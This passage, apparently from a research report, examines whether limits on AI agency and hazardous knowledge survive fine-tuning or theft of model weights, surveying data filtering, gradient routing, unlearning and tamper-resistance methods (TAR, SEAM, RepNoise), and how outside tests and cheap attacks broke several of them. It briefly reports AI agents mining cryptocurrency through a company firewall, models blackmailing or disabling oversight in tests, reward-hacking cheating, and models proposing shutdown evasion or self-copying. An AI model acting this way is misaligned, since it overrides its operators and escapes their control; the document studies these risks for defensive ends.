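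The study suggests that a holder can't get around weak general agency by practising one subject intensively. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge its limits, including a fairly small set of challenges and simple scaffolds. They also left out AI research, the area closest to general agency, where they expected further training to add little for the same reason as in hacking. The comparison with o3 is now mostly of historical interest, since both models are far behind those of late 2026.

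### Are long tasks as cheap as short ones?

Limits on AI agency built in by training probably don't survive fine-tuning and weight theft. Singhal and colleagues tested Nemotron 3.5 Super on SWE-bench Verified and DeepSWE, a benchmark of long engineering tasks that its makers wrote from scratch. They varied the amount of fine-tuning and added mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The mid-training data was mostly whole software projects and their histories, with about 10 percent records of agents.

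| Mid-training | Fine-tuning | SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33 billion tokens | 71.3% | 6.4% |
| None | 100 billion tokens | 72.9% | 11.7% |
| 280 billion tokens | 33 billion tokens | 72.1% | 12.4% |
| 280 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens | 74.3% | 15.7% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the least-trained version scored within three points of the best. On DeepSWE, the same increase in training more than doubled the score, but the model still failed about 84 percent of the tasks. The training in the first row is therefore enough for someone who holds the weights and wants an agent for short jobs, but an agent for long projects would need more training than any version of this model received.

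Length may not explain the whole gap. DeepSWE is also harder, and its tasks are new, so a model can't have seen the solutions during pretraining, as it could have with SWE-bench's older public projects. Each row also comes from a single run on one kind of model.

Shen and colleagues' agent shows a similar pattern on an easier test. They trained it only on records of up to about 32,000 tokens. When they also limited the record to that length in testing, it did about as well as Devstral Small 2, scoring 49.5 percent against 50.0 percent. When they doubled the limit, their agent rose to 54.2 percent and Devstral Small 2 to 59.1 percent. With a limit of 256,000 tokens, Devstral Small 2 reached 68.0 percent.

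Long tasks should be more expensive to teach because each example is longer and good examples are rarer. Some examples are too long for the model to process at once, so *KLong* (2026) first teaches basic agent skills and then splits very long records into overlapping pieces, each beginning with the essential early material. In reinforcement learning, each attempt also takes a long time, and most fail. Reid and colleagues add that programming is an unusually favourable case because a computer can check the results. Long-term planning often has no correct answer to check against, and early mistakes affect everything that follows.

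Training is likely to get cheaper. Dang and colleagues got 122 successful attempts by training on half of their long records, compared with 110 from training on all of them, and training took 23 percent less time. They kept the records that a model gave the highest probability after some short training. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) used 73 billion tokens of mid-training to outperform an earlier method that had used more than twice as many.

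If the developer of the coding model never taught it to work on long projects, it would start out roughly where Nemotron 3.5 Super was after the smallest amount of fine-tuning, good at short jobs and poor at long ones. The holder would still have to pay for the expensive part of the training, because only the cheap part would already be done.

Even the largest amount of training in the table, 380 billion tokens, takes about 2.7 × 10²² operations, which would cost about $40,000 at the ideal rates used above. The real cost might be several times higher, which would deter most individuals but not a company, a criminal group or a state. Good records of long projects, and the expertise to use them, would be harder to obtain than the computing, although NVIDIA has now published much of its method.

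The easiest source of such records is another agent that can already do the work. But Shen and colleagues found that a model trained this way rarely gets much better than its teacher. A holder with access to a good enough teacher could often just use the teacher, so training the stolen model makes most sense when it is better in some other way, such as knowing more about the subject or running without anyone else's filters.

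## Does it help never to teach the capability in the first place?

Leaving scientific knowledge out of training helps a great deal. Models that had never seen texts on hazardous biology withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models that were given protection after training. Agency is harder to leave out, because models don't learn to plan and persist from any small set of documents. Nobody appears to have published an attempt to filter planning or tool use out of training data.

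### Filtering documents

A developer filters pretraining data by running a program that deletes documents on the unwanted subject before training starts. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such a program for hazardous biology. Its first stage keeps any document containing fewer than two terms such as "pathogen" from a long list. Over 90 percent of documents pass this stage, which takes almost no computing. A small classifier trained to distinguish hazardous biology from ordinary biology then checks the rest. The filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing as the training.

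"Deep Ignorance" trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. The strictest filter used the word list without the classifier and removed every document the list flagged, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects.

On the biology part of WMDP, the quiz used in the relearning experiments, a model can score 46 percent by always choosing the longest answer, and the unfiltered model's training stopped soon after its score passed 50 percent. To better measure what the models knew about hazardous biology, O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could get right from the answer options alone. They also made a harder version that doesn't show the model the options together, and the filtered models scored no better than chance on it.

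They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about hazardous biology, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted throughout, whereas earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on hazardous text.

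However, these models were small and were not trained as assistants or agents. The attack also used only 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the 550 billion used in the original training.

Filtering also fails when the prompt supplies the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no version of the model withstood fine-tuning combined with a prompt containing the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could simply read it, so the model adds little. That argument doesn't apply to agency, because someone who finds the record of a finished coding project still has to do the next project, and a model that can imitate the record from its prompt would do it for them.

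### Filtering words

Deleting whole documents is a crude way to filter training data, because unwanted material can appear in documents about something else. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from phrases quoted in English documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives this example to explain why it filters single tokens. It tries to remove medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while preserving biology. A small classifier marks each token as medical or not. One version of the method leaves the marked tokens in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them. A stricter version replaces them with a blank.

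They measure the effect as a slowdown. If C is the computing spent on the filtered model, and C′ is the computing with which an unfiltered model would have become equally good at predicting medical text, then

slowdown = C / C′.

For their largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was about 30-fold when they filtered documents and over 7,000-fold when they blanked out tokens. Both slowdowns grew with model size. The filtered models scored close to chance on medical licensing questions, and one model, asked about a medical condition, wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". The filtered models' scores fell slightly in biology but not in other subjects.

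Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they caught up with an unfiltered one. The model with blanked-out tokens needed 13 times as much text as a model treated with the unlearning method RMU, while the model with filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as much. Document filtering did far better in *Deep Ignorance*. The subjects, model sizes and filters all differ, so it is hard to say why. Perhaps documents on other topics mention medicine more often than they mention dangerous pathogens, so a document filter misses more of the medical text.

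A developer can still train a filtered model to refuse. After the same refusal training, the models with blanked-out tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse other questions more often.

### Putting the skill in a removable part

Any filter makes mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98 percent of hazardous documents, but more than half of the documents it flags are harmless. Gradient routing is meant to make such mistakes matter less. It leaves the hazardous text in the training data and confines what the model learns from it to a reserved part of the network, which the developer deletes afterwards.

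In their version, the weights are divided into a part to keep and a part to drop. For examples labelled "hazardous", the training program calculates updates for all the weights but applies only those for the part to drop. On clearly harmless text, it switches that part off, so the model learns to work without it. Uncertain examples can change both parts, but once the part to drop has specialised in the hazardous subject, unlabelled hazardous examples mostly change that part.

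The first experiments, in *Gradient Routing* (2024), included one that routed just 20 virology-related tokens in a model with 0.7 billion weights. Shilov and colleagues trained a smaller model, with 254 million weights, on English Wikipedia and removed biology. They measured how much biology text it took to return each version to the level of an ordinary model.

| Method | Biology text needed to catch up |
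| --- | --- |
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million tokens |
| Gradient routing | 92 million tokens |

Gradient routing resisted fine-tuning for as long as the strict filter did, without discarding the neighbouring subjects. However, it slowed the learning of everything else by about 6 percent.

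In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with a separate removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. In models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, deleting a module had nearly the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data. When only half of the data had labels, deleting modules worked better than filtering. The filtered model was as good at the unwanted subjects as an ordinary model 85 percent of the way through training, while the model with its modules deleted was only as good as one 60 percent of the way through.

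Even 60 percent is a much smaller loss than a 7,000-fold slowdown. Roland and colleagues suggest that in small models, most of the skill at predicting specialised text is general skill with language, which the models also learn from the rest of the data. They expect any method of this kind to struggle when the unwanted capability overlaps heavily with a wanted one, which is a bad sign for using such methods to limit agency.

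They also propose that a developer could serve everyone from one model and switch on the modules only for trusted customers. This would be convenient for the developer, but a stolen file would contain all the modules, and the thief could turn them on without any training. The method protects against someone who has the model file only if the developer deletes the module from every copy that person might get.

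Gradient routing can also work on behaviour. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, routed a model's cheating during reinforcement learning into a removable part of the model, and deleting that part almost eliminated the cheating. Agents also learn much of their skill through reinforcement learning, so a developer could try the same with persistence. The developer would still need to test how long the limit survived fine-tuning.

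### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh network

A developer may notice only after pretraining that a model has a skill it shouldn't have. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to get some of the benefit of filtering at that point, using distillation, the technique that rivals use to copy a model through its answers.

Their first experiment explains why this might work. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to give the same outputs as the English-only one, until the two matched almost perfectly. A little fine-tuning on Korean quickly restored the bilingual model's Korean. But when they trained a new network with random weights to match the same outputs, it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The bilingual model's weights still held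 knowledge of Korean, which the new network could not learn from the outputs.

Next they used an unlearned model as the teacher, which a real developer could do. The new network was again much slower to relearn the removed capability, in some cases almost as slow as a model trained on filtered data. The result also held for arithmetic skills, where they removed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction. Arithmetic is a little closer to agency than biology is, because long multiplication is made of additions, as a long coding job is made of short ones.

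Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. Each weight w becomes

(1 − α)w + αβN,

where N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (nothing left of the original). Distillation from the undamaged, unlearned model then restores the wanted skills. More damage makes the limit last longer and the repair cost more. At the strongest setting, the method was as robust as filtering and retraining, for 60 to 80 percent of the computing, and only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data needed labels.

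The method did less well on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion weights. It made hazardous knowledge slower to return, but scores on a general knowledge test fell by about 5 percent, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair, which used an amount of text equal to 0.015 percent of the original pretraining data. A developer could run a longer repair, but nobody has shown that this works at the scale of current models.

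### Where filtering has failed

OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss, where halving some of the biology data had no clear effect. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that the success of filtering may depend on how a developer does it. The half that OpenAI left in may also have limited the effect. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added mistakes to accurate labels, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective. They worry that a large enough model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

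Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering training data can build lasting limits when it covers an entire field of science or engineering, but not when it targets narrow scientific topics or what they call propensities, such as writing toxic text or complying with harmful requests. In some experiments, models trained without toxic text were easier to provoke into bad behaviour than models that had seen it. O'Brien and colleagues tested one such family of models and found that filtering didn't consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning.

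They suspect the difference comes from how precise the missing information is. A model can't work out the details of a virus from general text, and only a few documents contain them. But it can learn to be rude, or to try to do what a user asks, without any particular document.

### What 10,000 steps cost

Even where filtering works, the protection may cost little to overcome. Casper and colleagues object that thousands of steps of fine-tuning "may only take minutes and cost tens of dollars". The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took longer but cost roughly that much. Each ran for about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $70 at the rate used above of $2 an hour per processor. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms, because anyone equipped to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more.

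They hope instead that attackers will struggle to get the data. WMDP's texts and questions cost over $200,000 to produce, even though they are deliberately fairly harmless. Collecting good material for a real attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts, some of whom would refuse to help.

Never teaching the capability is a much weaker defence for agency, because records of agents at work are neither secret nor dangerous in themselves, and only records of very long projects are hard to get.

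### Could a developer filter out agency?

Human writing is full of people who want something and try to get it. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* argues that models develop a tendency to pursue goals by learning to predict such text, and that reinforcement learning then strengthens it. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term "implicit agency" for this kind of goal-directed behaviour, which the developer didn't specify. Explicit agency comes from a scaffold that prompts the model to keep going until the task is done.

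Its most striking example is a December 2025 report by researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba, who found that one of their agents had opened a connection through the company's firewall and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. LawZero also cites laboratory tests in which models resorted to blackmail or disabled their own oversight, though it grants that parts of these tests were contrived. It acknowledges that such studies usually don't trace the behaviour to a cause. Reinforcement learning that rewards finishing a task might be enough to make agents do things nobody asked for, regardless of what the model had learned from novels.

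If the capability comes from pretraining text, filtering it out would be impossible. Suppose that a tenth of GLM-4.5's 23 trillion training tokens show someone pursuing a goal, and that a filter catches 98 percent of them. The filter would remove more than 2 trillion tokens of history, fiction, repair manuals and bug reports, and still miss 46 billion. The model would also lose much of what makes it useful for short tasks.

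A developer could instead delete only the records of AI agents and their tool calls from the pretraining data, since their format makes them easy to recognise. This would probably add little work for a holder of the weights who wants only short jobs done, because Nemotron 3.5 Super became a good agent for short jobs even though its pretraining data contained almost no such records. It might add more work for a holder who wants long jobs done.

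Prompts could supply part of what the model wasn't taught, as they did with the missing biology knowledge and the AppWorld tasks. An example in the prompt might help less if the model had never been trained on text showing an agent at work, but nobody has tested this.

The tendency to carry on without asking looks like a propensity that filtering handles badly. The ability to finish a long project is more like knowledge, because a model can clearly lack it, but it doesn't belong to a field that a classifier could identify. A more realistic target might be the knowledge an agent would need to evade its overseers. Rathi and Radford suggest filtering out text about how developers test and monitor models. They expect their results to extend to this but haven't tried it. A model without that knowledge could still work through a long coding project on its own.

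### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping agency in the training data but leaving it out of what the model is trained to do. The proposed system, Scientist AI, has two parts. One generates theories that could explain a set of observations, and the other uses these theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Training rewards accurate probabilities and never rewards the system for making something happen in the world.

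An accurate forecaster could still influence events, for example if people act on its election forecasts. To avoid this, the system can answer as if it didn't exist or had no effect on the world. It is supposed to understand agents, including deceptive ones, well enough to predict them without becoming an agent itself.

Scientist AI is still mostly a plan. LawZero, its developer, presents it as a system that never acquires the drive to pursue goals. LawZero's post gives no test results and leaves the question of whether the design "holds up in reality" for a later post.

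Bengio and colleagues admit that a bad actor could turn the system into an agent. The user asks it what to do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, reports what happened, and asks again. This is the scaffold loop from earlier, with a forecaster in place of a chat model. In symbols, if G is the goal and h the record so far, the program around the model picks the action a with the highest

P(G | a, h),

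which is just the kind of probability that Scientist AI is meant to estimate well. Nobody has to change the weights, so a count of fine-tuning steps would put the cost of removing this limit at zero. Someone would still have to come up with good candidate actions, but the system could help with that too, or an ordinary language model could suggest them.

Their technical remedy is a guardrail. Before an agent acts, another copy of Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and the guardrail blocks the action if

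P(harm | a, h) > t,

where t is the risk that the operator is willing to accept. This could work well while the developer runs the system, and it could supervise ordinary agents as well. But the guardrail is a check between the model and the world, so a holder can leave it out or set t to 1.

Bengio and colleagues designed Scientist AI to prevent accidental loss of control. They call for backing the guardrail with laws and with security around the system to protect against deliberate misuse, but that security has already failed once someone has taken the weights.

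## Can a model be trained to resist later training?

A developer that can't leave a skill out of a model can still try to make the skill hard to add later. Several research groups have built models that withstand some harmful fine-tuning. However, outside tests have confirmed resistance for only several hundred fine-tuning steps, and one of the best-known designs left its model almost unable to do school mathematics. These designs all protect against hazardous knowledge or harmful answers, and their inventors did not test them on limits to agency.

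### Where the idea came from

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, wanted a released model to be no better a starting point for a harmful task than a network with random weights. If an attacker has n examples of the task, the advantage of starting from the released model is

A(n) = S(released model, n) − S(random network, n),

where S is the best score the attacker can reach after trying many fine-tuning settings. The developer wants A to be zero or less for the harmful task, while the model stays good at its intended one. A thief would then gain nothing on the harmful task by stealing the weights.

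Researchers tried to make a tiny language model resist fine-tuning for a forbidden task. The model read short biographies. The permitted task was to name the person's profession, and the forbidden one was to identify their gender after the researchers had replaced every pronoun with "they". During training, the researchers repeatedly simulated an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusted the starting weights so that it would fail. The simulated attacks lasted only 16 steps, but even when attackers fine-tuned the finished model for up to 1,000 steps and picked the best of 50 settings, it identified gender about as badly as a random network. When the researchers trained the gender information away without simulating attacks, fine-tuning brought it back.

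Classifying biographies is a very simple task. The method also requires the developer to define the harmful task in advance and collect data on it, which is much easier for gender identification than for agency.

### TAR

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the same idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their method, TAR (tampering attack resistance), looks for weights θ that minimise

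λ₁ × E[L₁(attack(θ))] + λ₂ × L₂(θ).

Here attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, L₁ measures how much of the forbidden ability the attack has recovered, and E is the average over different attacks. L₂ measures the damage to useful abilities, combining the ordinary training loss on useful text with a penalty for any change in the model's internal activity on that text. The two λs set how much weight L₁ and L₂ each get. Ordinary unlearning uses a similar formula but measures the forbidden ability in the model as released, not after a simulated attack as TAR does.

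Before the first round, the developer applies ordinary unlearning, which scrambles the model's internal activity on hazardous text. Each round of TAR then goes as follows:

1. The training program copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At several points along the way, it tests the copy on a separate batch of hazardous text and calculates which change to the weights would have made the attack less successful.
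3. It calculates which change would best preserve the original model's performance on useful text.
4. It adds the two changes together, applies them to the original model and throws the copy away.

Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 such rounds. As a shortcut, the procedure calculates a change for the attacked copy and applies it to the original. An exact calculation would have to trace how each original weight affects all 64 steps of the attack, which would take far too much computation.

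The choice of L₁ turned out to matter a lot. When the researchers tried to make the attacker's loss as high as possible, the model learned to make it shoot up in the first few steps, after which the attack recovered. They had more success with entropy,

H = −Σ p(w) log p(w),

where p(w) is the probability that the model gives to the next word w. Entropy is highest when the model considers every word equally likely. Training for high entropy eventually held back the simulated attacker at every step. In one test of 1,000 steps, the attacker's loss never fell below 7, which corresponds to giving the correct next word a probability of about 1 in 1,100.

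Tamirisa and colleagues used 26 attacks in biology and 24 each in chemistry and cybersecurity for their main tests. The attacks differed in their data, settings and fine-tuning method, and lasted 500 steps by default. The table shows scores on the WMDP quiz, where guessing gives 25 percent, and on general knowledge outside the forbidden subject.

| | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
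| Undefended model | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| TAR, before attack | 28.1% | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| TAR, average after attacks | 35.2% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| RMU, average after attacks | 64.9% | 46.0% | 42.2% |
| Other knowledge, undefended | 67.3% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| Other knowledge, TAR | 54.7% | 56.5% | 60.7% |

On average, TAR did far better than RMU, the unlearning method from the relearning experiments, but an attacker needs only one method that works. TAR's resistance varied when the attacker used low-rank adapters or unfamiliar training settings. An earlier version had also failed against a kind of attack that the developers hadn't simulated. Adding that attack to the training cut its average score from 58.7 to 29.7 percent. Developers can fix known weaknesses this way, but someone who has the weights can still search for others.

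Tamirisa and colleagues also tried TAR on refusals, which are closer to the coding model's habit of stopping to ask. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 72.5 percent for the ordinary model. Along with this small gain, the model's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. TAR has therefore produced good results only for knowledge, and there is little reason yet to expect results as good for a trained habit.

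### SEAM

An attacker who removes a limit usually wants the rest of the model to keep working. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduces SEAM, a method meant to tie the model's useful abilities to the limit, so that removing the limit also damages those abilities.

The method works on gradients. A gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the loss rises when that weight increases, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. Let g₁ be the gradient for harmful examples and g₂ the gradient for useful ones. If the attacker takes a small step of size η to lower the harmful loss, the useful loss changes by roughly

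−η g₁ · g₂ = −η |g₁| |g₂| cos φ,

where φ is the angle between the gradients. If they point in similar directions, cos φ is positive, so the attacker's step lowers the useful loss as well. If they point in opposite directions, cos φ is −1 and every step towards harmful behaviour makes the model worse at useful tasks.

SEAM trains the model to bring the two gradients into opposition. Its full loss is

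L = L₁ + α L₂ + β cos φ,

where α and β are constants. L₁ falls as the model gets worse at predicting harmful answers, so an attacker has to take more steps and does more damage on the way. L₂ trains the model to refuse harmful requests, which also keeps its other abilities stable. Wang and colleagues checked what each part contributes by removing it. Without the cosine term, attacks no longer hurt general ability. Without L₂, the model was close to guessing on general tests even before an attack.

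Minimising cos φ exactly would require knowing how each weight affects the gradient of every other weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is a table of about 5 × 10¹⁹ numbers. SEAM instead estimates the effect by comparing gradients at slightly different weights. Even so, adding the cosine term roughly tripled training time.

On Llama-2-7B, the defence lowered the average score on four general tests only from 51.6 to 50.8 percent. Wang and colleagues then attacked the model by fine-tuning it on 1,000 harmful examples, usually for 250 steps. They counted an attack as successful if harmfulness rose above 10 percent while the general score stayed above 30 percent. None of their main attacks met both conditions. Gentle attacks failed to make the model harmful, and the strongest one brought its general score below 30 percent.

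SEAM did slightly worse by the same standard in another test, where the researchers trained the defence on half of the 14 categories of harm in their data and attacked with the other half. The gentlest attack reached a harmfulness of 11.7 percent and left the general score at 49.7 percent, so the attack would narrowly count as a success. SEAM still helped, since the undefended model reached a harmfulness of 27.1 percent under the same attack.

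The "self-destructive" defence is also less final than its name suggests. Anyone with an untouched copy of the model can try again, so the defence fails if even one attempt succeeds without ruining the model. Wang and colleagues tested SEAM against several attacks adapted to it, but they have not tested it on very large models, and they call for more research on attacks that try to preserve general ability.

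### Representation noising

Representation noising, or RepNoise, goes after the internal activity that harmful training would build on. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, argue that most safety training leaves this activity intact and merely routes around it, which would explain why harmful behaviour returns so fast. Their loss is

L = L(useful) + α L(noise) − β L(harmful).

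L(useful) and L(harmful) are ordinary prediction losses, and the minus sign means that the model gets worse at harmful text. L(noise) measures how far the model's internal activity Z on harmful text X is from random noise. The reasoning behind it is that later layers of a network can only work with what earlier layers pass on. If Y is the output and I is mutual information, then

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z).

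If the activity contains no information about the text, nothing the model computes from it can either. RMU also pushes activity towards a random pattern, but RepNoise does so in every layer. This depth seems essential. When Rosati and colleagues kept the earliest layers fixed during the defence training, an attack raised harmfulness to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.08 when they let every layer change.

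The defence is meant to slow down attackers, preserve the model's abilities, work against unseen harmful examples, and leave the model trainable for other purposes. In the main tests, the undefended Llama-2 model had a harmfulness score of 0.72 to 0.74 after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples, while the protected model stayed at 0.12 or 0.13. It also remained trainable, learning five harmless writing tasks about as well as the original.

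RepNoise only partly meets the third requirement. It worked against unseen types of harm from the same collection of questions, but attacks that used a different collection, stronger training or more data broke it. Rosati and colleagues report these results themselves, and they leave attempts to create malicious agents through reinforcement learning to future research.

### What happened when outsiders tested them

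The first version of the TAR paper claimed that TAR could resist up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested this claim and the one for RepNoise on the models that the methods' inventors had released. Most of the attacks they used were of kinds that the inventors had said the methods could withstand.

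Sometimes rerunning the same attack was enough to defeat the protection. The original RepNoise test had presented the attacker's data in the same order every time. Qi and colleagues shuffled the data, changed nothing else, and ran each attack five times. At two of the three training strengths, the most successful run made the protected model about as harmful as the unprotected one. They did the same with three attacks from the TAR paper. That paper had reported that two of them failed completely and one partly succeeded, but in the new tests the best run of each scored over 60 percent on the biology quiz, close to the undefended model's score.

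The original results were within the range of the new ones, so the inventors hadn't misreported them. But they had reported a single result from a wide range, and someone with the weights can repeat the attack and keep the best result. The attack succeeded more consistently after switching to commonly used training software or slightly changing its settings. TAR seemed to work partly by making the first few updates so large that they disrupted training, which can stop a careless attacker without removing the knowledge from the model.

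Qi and colleagues also found that, without any fine-tuning, TAR's first released model scored at chance on the biology quiz in the standard format but above 45 percent when they put the same questions in its usual conversation format. Tamirisa and colleagues traced the higher score to biology material that had got into the text meant to preserve useful abilities, and they fixed the problem in a second version. They also found that a fault in the shuffling software had made their tests repeat orderings from the training. In their current paper, they claim resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps and acknowledge that results vary at 1,000.

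Casper and colleagues reach a similar figure for the whole field. They write that developers often claim their published defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but that in other researchers' tests the best defences withstood "only around several hundred steps" of fine-tuning. Part of this gap arises because one figure counts examples and the other counts steps, and 10,000 examples in batches of 64 make only about 156 steps. Their evidence runs only to about 2025, so newer defences may do better.

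Several hundred steps may be an overestimate. In the relearning experiments described earlier, TAR lasted only 66 steps at the strongest setting. The 10,000-step attacks on filtered models cost about $70 each. At the same rate, 500 steps would cost less than $4, which would hardly deter someone who had already stolen the weights.

Tamper resistance is also a measure of how much skilled work an attack takes, and that work is getting easier. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, argues that once attackers have a model that can do the engineering for them, a defence can only raise their costs. Qi and colleagues' attacks mostly required patience and some experience with training software, and a coding agent could supply both.

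Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that defences built against fine-tuning also failed against methods that need no training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues for this reason that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete definition of tamper resistance. Someone who runs a model on their own machines can also change its prompts and internal activity, often with fewer resources than fine-tuning requires.

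Qi and colleagues suggest that inventors of defenses make narrower claims, as the makers of safes do. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A comparable claim for a model would apply only to attackers with specified methods, data and budget.

### The price in useful ability

Ruining a model is an easy way to make it resist misuse, so a defence should also be judged by how capable it leaves the model. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR lowered general knowledge scores by 10.6 percentage points on average, which is serious but perhaps tolerable. Qi and colleagues ran a wider set of tests on the second TAR model and found much larger losses.

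| Test | Before TAR | After TAR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU: general knowledge, multiple choice | 65.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K: school mathematics | 74.4 | 4.8 |
| BBH: varied reasoning problems | 56.1 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval: short programming tasks | 54.7 | 21.1 |
| HEx-PHI: harmful requests answered | 4.3 | 18.8 |

The protected model often produced nonsense when it had to write out an answer. The original tests probably missed this because choosing one of four options doesn't reveal it. The model also garbled its answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" The last row, where a higher number is worse, shows that a defence meant to make the model safer in biology made it more willing to answer other harmful requests.

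These losses would rule out the present form of TAR for the coding model, because a developer who wants to limit how long the model works alone still needs it to write short programs. The losses also fit TAR's poor general score in TamperBench.

SEAM and RepNoise seem to damage a model's general abilities much less than TAR does, but the evidence comes from their inventors. RepNoise lost at most two points on any of five general tests, but all five were multiple choice and could have missed the kind of damage that Qi and colleagues found in TAR. The evidence for SEAM is somewhat better. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the protected model scored 17.3 percent and the original 18.8 percent, a small loss on a test that TAR's model failed almost completely. But the original model was already weak at mathematics, so it had less to lose.

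### Does resistance also block correction?

Training changes a model's weights according to the data and settings used, regardless of who runs it. A model that resists an attacker's changes may therefore also resist changes that its developer or a legitimate user needs to make.

Suppose the coding model treats a line in a project file as if the user had given approval. To correct this, the developer has to retrain the model on when to stop and whom to ask. A defence that protects the model's habit of stopping could make this retraining harder, or cause it to damage the model. The more durable the limit, the more important it is to get it right before training in the protection.

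*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) describes this as a conflict between two kinds of steerability. Safety requires that a model's builders can reliably change its behaviour, while security requires that attackers can't, and builders and attackers can use the same techniques on open-weight models. Depending on a short addition to the prompt, the open-weight model Qwen3-30B Instruct proposed actions such as evading shutdown or copying itself in either 82 percent or 3 percent of scenarios. The experiment shows how easily people can steer a current model in either direction, but it didn't test a tamper-resistant model.

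The conflict is less severe when the forbidden subject is narrow. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned their biology-protected model on economics texts, its economics score rose from 59.7 to 64.7 percent and its hazardous-biology score stayed near 30 percent. Wang and colleagues also found that SEAM's models learned harmless tasks about as well as the original model did. These defences resist particular kinds of training, but none makes the model act to prevent changes, as an AI system trying to protect its goals might.

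A developer can also get around its own defence by keeping a copy of the model from before the defence training, correcting that copy, and applying the defence again. This takes extra computing and leaves the developer with an unprotected copy to guard. The defence most affects legitimate holders, because they have only the protected version. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that such users would have to keep forbidden material out of their training data or end up with a model that performs poorly. An economics company can easily avoid texts on hazardous biology, but a software company that wants to fine-tune the coding model on its own projects would have trouble avoiding records of long tasks.

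### What it would take to protect a limit on agency

A developer that applied these methods to the coding model would need examples of what to block, such as records of overnight projects, and examples of what to preserve, such as short supervised tasks. But the two have much in common, because a long project is made of short tasks.

Henderson and colleagues' original goal of making a stolen model no better a starting point than a random network would therefore be unachievable. Any model that can write a function is a better starting point for a long programming project than a network that can't produce a sentence. A realistic goal would be to make the coding model no easier to turn into an agent than a similar model that had never learned agentic work. Even then, turning it into an agent for short jobs may cost only a few thousand dollars.

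SEAM would run into the overlap directly. Suppose that the gradient for long projects is mostly the gradient for short tasks, with a small part of its own:

g(long) = 0.9 g(short) + 0.1 g(extra).

Training on long projects damages short tasks only if the two gradients point in opposing directions, so that g(long) · g(short) is negative. This requires the part of g(extra) that opposes g(short) to be more than nine times as large as g(short). The factor of nine depends on invented proportions, and SEAM can change the gradients as it trains. SEAM has already separated harmful from harmless answers, which share a language and much of their vocabulary. However, those answers differ in subject, while a long coding record may contain passages almost identical to those in a short one.

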